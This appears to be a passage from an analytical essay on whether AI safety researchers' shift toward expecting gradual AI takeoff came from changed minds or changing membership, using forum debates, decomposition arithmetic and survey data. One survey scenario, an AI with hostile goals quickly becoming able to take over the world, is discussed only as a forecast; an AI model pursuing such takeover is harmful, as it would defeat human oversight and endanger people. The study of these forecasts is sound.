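Nobody in the table who moved toward gradual takeoff had previously recorded a forecast of a sudden jump. Shah says he started from ignorance, and Garfinkel remembers having been convinced. Yudkowsky, who has the best earlier record, going back to 2008, did not move toward gradual takeoff. The records differ partly because newcomers rarely publish their first impressions, while the people who led the 2008 debate explained their views at length.

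Shah's work was difficult to grade because Google DeepMind's safety plan came out more than five years after he reported a shift in his view, and the April 2019 comment about his research is only probably his. The grade would have been a full "yes" if he had signed a comment in 2019 naming a project he had chosen because of that shift.

Garfinkel's tenfold drop is rated only "partly" for size because it covers alignment as well as takeoff. His doubts certainly led to his talk and draft on the classic arguments, but these are weak evidence of a change in work because he stayed in the same field.

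Kokotajlo wrote his year-by-year story of the near future before his second change of forecast. The story is unusually good evidence of what influenced him, but it doesn't show that the new forecast changed what he did next. His earlier view is rated only "partly" because it rests on a comment he apparently wrote.

Christiano is the only person who gave probabilities for both his old and new views of takeoff. Astral Codex Ten reported a figure that supports his old probability, but the comment giving his new figures has no confirmed date and may be from after 2022. The date of Ngo's report in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* is more certain, but he gave no overall probability before or after.

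### Whether events have tested the forecasts

Events have not clearly favoured either side, so people who changed their minds cannot easily check their new forecasts against what happened. In 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly reckoned with a mistaken prediction. Yudkowsky had once drawn a scale of intelligence that put Einstein only slightly above a "village idiot". He now agreed that he had underestimated the distance, but pointed out that AI had crossed it in about five years, less than 7% of its 75-year history.

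Even with the original text available, other people in the discussion disagreed about what Yudkowsky's old forecast had said and what he had been wrong about. One had read the original scale as a claim about how much room there is above human intelligence, which recent progress does not test. Shlegeris accepted this reading and withdrew his criticism, calling it sloppy. Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that the criticism had been right, because the mistake concerned how long AI would take to get from one level to the other.

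Someone then asked whether anything since 2018 was relevant to the takeoff debate. World output had not doubled in four years, and AI had had no discernible effect on it, so takeoff had not started by Christiano's definition. Another participant thought it had started, because AI was already speeding up programming and mathematics. The reply was that if takeoff had begun in 2025, or was about to begin, it came before weaker AI had transformed the world, which Christiano would call a fast takeoff.

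The arithmetic supports this reply. A four-year doubling that starts in 2025 cannot finish before 2029. One that started in 2023 could finish in 2027, but after two years of 3% growth, output would have to grow by about 37% in each of the remaining two. Anyone who expects AI to double the economy in a single year before the end of the decade must therefore expect either a fast takeoff by Christiano's test or an extraordinary change in growth almost immediately. AI's abilities could improve smoothly in either case.

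There is also evidence from AI revenue. Someone who appears to be Christiano suggested treating the fast-takeoff view as a forecast that AI will earn somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year before takeoff, with equal probability for each factor of ten. That range contains six factors of ten. When AI earns $1 billion a year and there has been no jump, two of the six are gone. If the slow-takeoff view had predicted this with certainty, the odds should move toward it by a factor of

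1 / (1 − 2/6) = 1.5

At $100 billion the factor would be 3. This is a reasonable way to learn from events before any doubling, but people who expected a sudden jump never agreed to that range. The writer complained that they made too few predictions to score.

One participant in the 2025 discussion reread part of the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky and thought Christiano looked "mildly better". Christiano had predicted larger revenues and investment before AGI and a smoother rise in coding ability, though he seemed to have been wrong about the chip company Nvidia. Yudkowsky had won the bet on the Mathematical Olympiad and had mostly avoided other confident predictions.

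## Did the field change its mind or its membership?

In July 2020, Ben Garfinkel, Max Daniel and Rohin Shah argued about this question in the Q&A thread for Garfinkel's podcast interview. Together they raised most of the possible explanations.

Garfinkel thought people had become less likely to expect a sudden jump, but he found little new evidence that might explain the change. The main arguments for gradual progress were not new. People had also become more hopeful as they noticed how machine learning differs from older, hand-programmed AI, but machine learning had largely replaced the older methods by the time Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' 2020 results were new, but they made a sudden jump seem more likely.

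Garfinkel concluded that the community had made a mistake, either by taking too long to reach the newer views or by recently adopting views that were wrong. He blamed too much deference, as well as too little criticism of the classic arguments in the years just after Bostrom's book. He also mentioned that many people with "less doom-y views" had joined and influenced the community. He did not consider this a very fundamental explanation, perhaps because it doesn't explain why the newcomers thought differently.

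Daniel thought the field's views had changed mainly because of newcomers. Most people he could think of who had a considered view of takeoff in 2017 still held roughly the same view, and so did he. His impression was that a younger generation had arrived who tended to have backgrounds in machine learning and to agree more with Christiano than with MIRI. He named Shah, Adam Gleave and Garfinkel himself as members of this generation who had become somewhat prominent. He attributed the different views of the field's best-known people to this turnover. He called the change largely sociological, because many more people had trained in machine learning after its successes.

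Daniel also doubted that the field had a dominant view to abandon. When he began talking to researchers in mid-2016, MIRI's position and Christiano's were both already recognisable, and neither seemed especially prominent. If the field was already divided, its average may have started lower than Garfinkel remembered, which would leave less of a shift to explain.

Daniel had also seen how little the two sides talked. For months he had shared an office with people whose views he thought were "really off", and he had never discussed those views with them. People had spent dozens of hours trying out conversation formats meant to help opponents understand each other. Daniel thought these had largely failed, though other thoughtful people wanted to put much more time into them.

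Shah replied that none of the people Daniel had named came from machine learning. He was doing a PhD in programming languages before he joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Gleave had worked on distributed systems, and Garfinkel was in international relations. Christiano's PhD was in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that they all chose to work with machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach and expected to achieve more this way. He sometimes heard that people who start out liking mathematics join MIRI and people who start out liking machine learning join places like OpenAI, and he thought this explained the disagreement poorly.

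Daniel accepted the correction and edited his comment. He still thought that more people with machine-learning backgrounds were joining the field, but said he had overstated the effect and that his explanation was clearly false for Shah, Gleave and Christiano. He was a counterexample himself, since his background was in pure mathematics but he had long been sceptical of MIRI's research and more optimistic about Christiano's.

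Shah's reply refutes Daniel's explanation of why the newcomers held their views, but not the claim that they already held them when they arrived. If they did, their arrival would have lowered the average without anyone changing their mind. But Shah was talking about how to do safety research, which is a separate question from takeoff. Shah and Garfinkel, two of the three people Daniel gave as examples of an influx, say they changed their minds about takeoff.

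### Who counts as the field

Garfinkel and Daniel may also have been describing different groups. Shah suggested that one difference in what they had heard might be due to location, the San Francisco Bay Area versus Europe. Elsewhere in the thread, Garfinkel said he didn't think the old ideas were very entrenched among safety researchers. When he raised problems with the classic arguments, the researchers he spoke to mostly did not disagree, though he warned that they weren't a random sample. He thought classic thinking was now more prominent outside the core of the field than within it, and that it still influenced which careers people chose.

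The average for the few dozen best-known researchers could therefore have fallen a long way while the average for everyone interested in AI risk fell much less. Daniel was mostly talking about the people whom others saw as leaders, and their average depends on who gets attention. Suppose a believer puts the chance of a sudden jump at 80% and a sceptic puts it at 20%. Someone who gets three quarters of their information about takeoff from the believer and the rest from the sceptic will hear an average of 65%. If the sceptic becomes better known and the shares reverse, the average falls to 35%, although neither has changed their mind or left the field.

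The silence that Daniel described could have a similar effect. If people who expect a jump stop talking to people who don't, each side will hear fewer opposing views and may think the other has shrunk. MIRI's long public silence on takeoff may also have led observers to think that more of its researchers had changed their minds than actually had.

### How much each group contributes

A change in a group's average can be split exactly among the people who stayed, joined and left. Let *s* be the share of the later group who were there all along, *j* the share who joined, and *l* the share of the earlier group who left. Then the change in the average equals

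*s* × (stayers now − stayers before) + *j* × (joiners − stayers before) − *l* × (leavers − stayers before)

Each bracket is a difference between two average forecasts. The last term has a minus sign because the average falls when people with high forecasts leave.

In an invented example, a field starts with 100 researchers. Twenty leave, 80 stay and 240 join, so the later field has 320 people. The table gives the average probability that each group assigns to a sudden jump.

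| Group | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 80 | 57.5% | 45% |
| Leavers | 20 | 70% | |
| Joiners | 240 | | 30% |
| Whole field | 100, then 320 | 60% | 33.75% |

Here *s* is 0.25, *j* is 0.75 and *l* is 0.2, which gives

- Stayers: 0.25 × (45 − 57.5) = −3.125 points
- Joiners: 0.75 × (30 − 57.5) = −20.625 points
- Leavers: −0.2 × (70 − 57.5) = −2.5 points

The average falls by 26.25 points, and only about 3.1 of them come from people who changed their minds. The 80 people who stayed went from thinking a jump more likely than not to thinking it less likely than not, and all of them could have written honest, detailed accounts of what persuaded them. Those accounts would refute the claim that only the membership changed, but the change in membership would still explain most of the fall.

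The stayers' contribution is small mainly because the newcomers outnumber them three to one. If only 20 people had joined, with everything else the same, the average would have fallen by 18 points, and the stayers would have accounted for 10 of those points. So how much revisions mattered depends on how fast the field grew. If the field had fewer than a hundred people in 2018, as Garfinkel estimated, a few dozen newcomers could noticeably change the average.

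Even with perfect data, there is more than one fair way to divide the credit. The formula compares joiners with what the stayers used to think. It would be just as reasonable to compare them with what the stayers think now:

(45 − 57.5) + 0.75 × (30 − 45) − 0.2 × (70 − 57.5) = −12.5 − 11.25 − 2.5 = −26.25

Now the stayers account for almost half of the same fall. The two answers differ because the changes overlap. If nobody had changed their mind, newcomers and leavers would still have brought the average down to about 37%, and if nobody had joined, it would have fallen to 45%. "Most of the shift came from new people" is true in this example if it means that the average would have fallen nearly as far without any revisions, but much less clearly true if it means that the revisions were too small to matter.

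### Newcomers persuaded on arrival

Some of the joiners may have been persuaded by the same arguments as the stayers. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* and Christiano's essay in the same month in 2019, find Christiano more convincing, and start work in the field that autumn. She would count as a joiner because she never held a different view as a member of the field. But she might well have expected a sudden jump if she had arrived in 2015, before Christiano wrote his essay.

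In the invented field, suppose the joiners would have put the chance of a jump at 50% on average if nobody had published the case for gradual takeoff. The published case then lowered their average by 20 points and the whole field's average by 0.75 × 20 = 15 points. If it also caused the stayers to change their minds, which lowered the field's average by about 3 points, it is responsible for about 18 of the 26 points. Daniel's account would then be right that the shift came mainly from the joiners, but wrong to call the cause sociological, because most of the shift would be due to argument.

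Arguments can also affect who joins the field. In 2015, someone who found a sudden jump implausible might have read the best-known case for worrying about AI, rejected it and gone into another field. After 2018, the same person could have read a case that didn't depend on a jump, and joined. The new arguments would then have lowered the field's average forecast of takeoff speed without changing anyone's own forecast. Garfinkel thought clarifying the arguments was useful mainly to organisations setting priorities and to people early in their careers choosing what to work on, so he expected it to affect who joined.

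People who leave the field raise a similar problem. Someone who stops expecting a jump may decide that AI is less urgent and move to another cause. The formula uses leavers' earlier forecasts, so it would count this change of mind only as a change in membership. Such cases would be especially hard to detect because people who have left have little reason to return to a forum and explain why.

Whether a person counts as a joiner or a stayer can also depend on the dates chosen. Shah started in 2017, so he is a newcomer who expects gradual takeoff if we compare 2016 with 2020, but a stayer who revised his forecast if we compare late 2017 with 2020.

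### What surveys of the field can show

No published survey seems to have asked AI safety researchers about takeoff on two dates. The closest evidence comes from *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), an online survey sent in August 2020 to 135 prominent safety and governance researchers, including people at MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute. Of these, 75 replied.

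Survey respondents estimated how likely it was that each of several scenarios was responsible, assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. In one scenario, "Superintelligence", a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their probability for this scenario since their first year in the field.

If every respondent answered this question, the 69% who lowered their estimate were about 52 people. Even if none of the 60 researchers who didn't reply had lowered theirs, nearly two in five of those invited had. This counts against the idea that hardly anyone changed their mind. It doesn't directly contradict Daniel's claim that few people changed their minds "in major ways", because a respondent who went from 20% to 15% would count towards the 69%.

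But Clarke and his colleagues warned that these respondents might have come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first, rather than to think a fast takeoff less plausible. Almost all the other scenarios had become widely known only in the previous four years or so, and people who learned of them would have had to give them a share of the total risk. Suppose someone gives a 6% chance to a catastrophe from a sudden takeoff and 2% to any other AI catastrophe. By these estimates, if AI causes a catastrophe, there is a 75% chance that a sudden takeoff is responsible. If they then read about new dangers and raise the 2% to 6%, that figure drops to 50%, although they still think a catastrophe from a sudden takeoff is as likely as before.

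The "Superintelligence" scenario also combines the claims that takeoff is quick, that it happens in one system, and that the system has hostile goals. Garfinkel had come to doubt the claims about both takeoff and goals, so the survey would count him among the 69% without showing which doubt mattered more. The question also relied on memory and covered one year for some respondents and perhaps a decade or more for others. The survey went only to people still in the field, so it can't show what people who had left thought.

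The organisers had hoped to learn which arguments motivated people, but they could not, because some respondents disagreed with or didn't understand the division of arguments into "general" and "specific". In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (2021), one organiser also suspected that people had interpreted the scenarios differently, so that some were answering different questions without anyone noticing, and thought interviews might have worked better for such a small group. The survey suggests that many people revised something related to takeoff, but it cannot show whether Christiano, AI Impacts or anyone else persuaded them.

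Researchers did not agree on a replacement for the old scenario. The survey's median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios it described, and 20% for anything else. For the "Superintelligence" scenario, a quarter of respondents gave 5% or less, a quarter gave 20% or more, and at least one gave 70% or more. Scott Alexander concluded in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, on Astral Codex Ten, that concerns had diversified a lot and that the field had no single picture of what would go wrong.

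He also noticed that people tended to worry slightly more about the dangers closest to their own work. People in policy gave more weight to war and misuse, and people in technical research gave more to design failures, with a gap of roughly 10% against 15%. Hiring more policy specialists would therefore make the field slightly less focused on the old scenario without anyone changing their mind. If their share rose from 20% to 50%, a five-point gap would change the average by 1.5 points.

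Machine-learning researchers, unlike safety researchers, have answered the same questions about takeoff several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents imagined that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people, then estimated what would happen next.

| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
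|---|---|---|---|
| Technological progress is explosive 2 years later | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Technological progress is explosive 30 years later | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans 2 years later | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI is vastly better than humans 30 years later | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| The argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

These answers hardly changed, even though machine-learning researchers did revise their timelines. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which they gave machines an even chance of reaching this level moved from 2060 to 2047. They had presumably seen much the same progress in AI as safety researchers had, but their typical view of what would follow did not change. This fits Garfinkel's doubt that new evidence was the whole explanation. If views among safety researchers did shift between 2016 and 2020, something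 more particular to their field probably contributed, such as Christiano's essay or the people they were recruiting.

The 2016 answers also give Daniel's account some support. If many newcomers did come from machine learning, they came from a field where the typical researcher already gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of matching them. But people who go into AI safety are unlikely to be typical machine learning researchers. The survey questions are also about how long takeoff lasts, so someone who expects an abrupt jump past human level could give the same answers as someone who expects a smooth but rapid rise.

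None of these comparisons follows the same people, and a steady median can hide individual changes that cancel out. *Forecasting AI Progress* did follow some. In 2019, 49 machine-learning researchers from the 2016 survey answered again, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that they did not significantly change their forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. That is a question about dates, not takeoff, and the group was small enough to make changes hard to detect. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average change among 49 people would have a standard error of

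25 / √49 ≈ 3.6 points

The average would then have to move by about seven points for the change to be statistically significant. The stayers' average in the invented example moved by 12.5 points, so even a survey of this size would probably have detected a revision that large.

To separate changes of mind from changes in membership, someone would have to ask safety researchers the same question about takeoff twice, find those who had left in between, and record when the others joined. The 75 people who answered Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey in 2020 would be a natural group to start with. But the three promised them that nobody else would see the raw answers, so only they could compare those answers with new ones.
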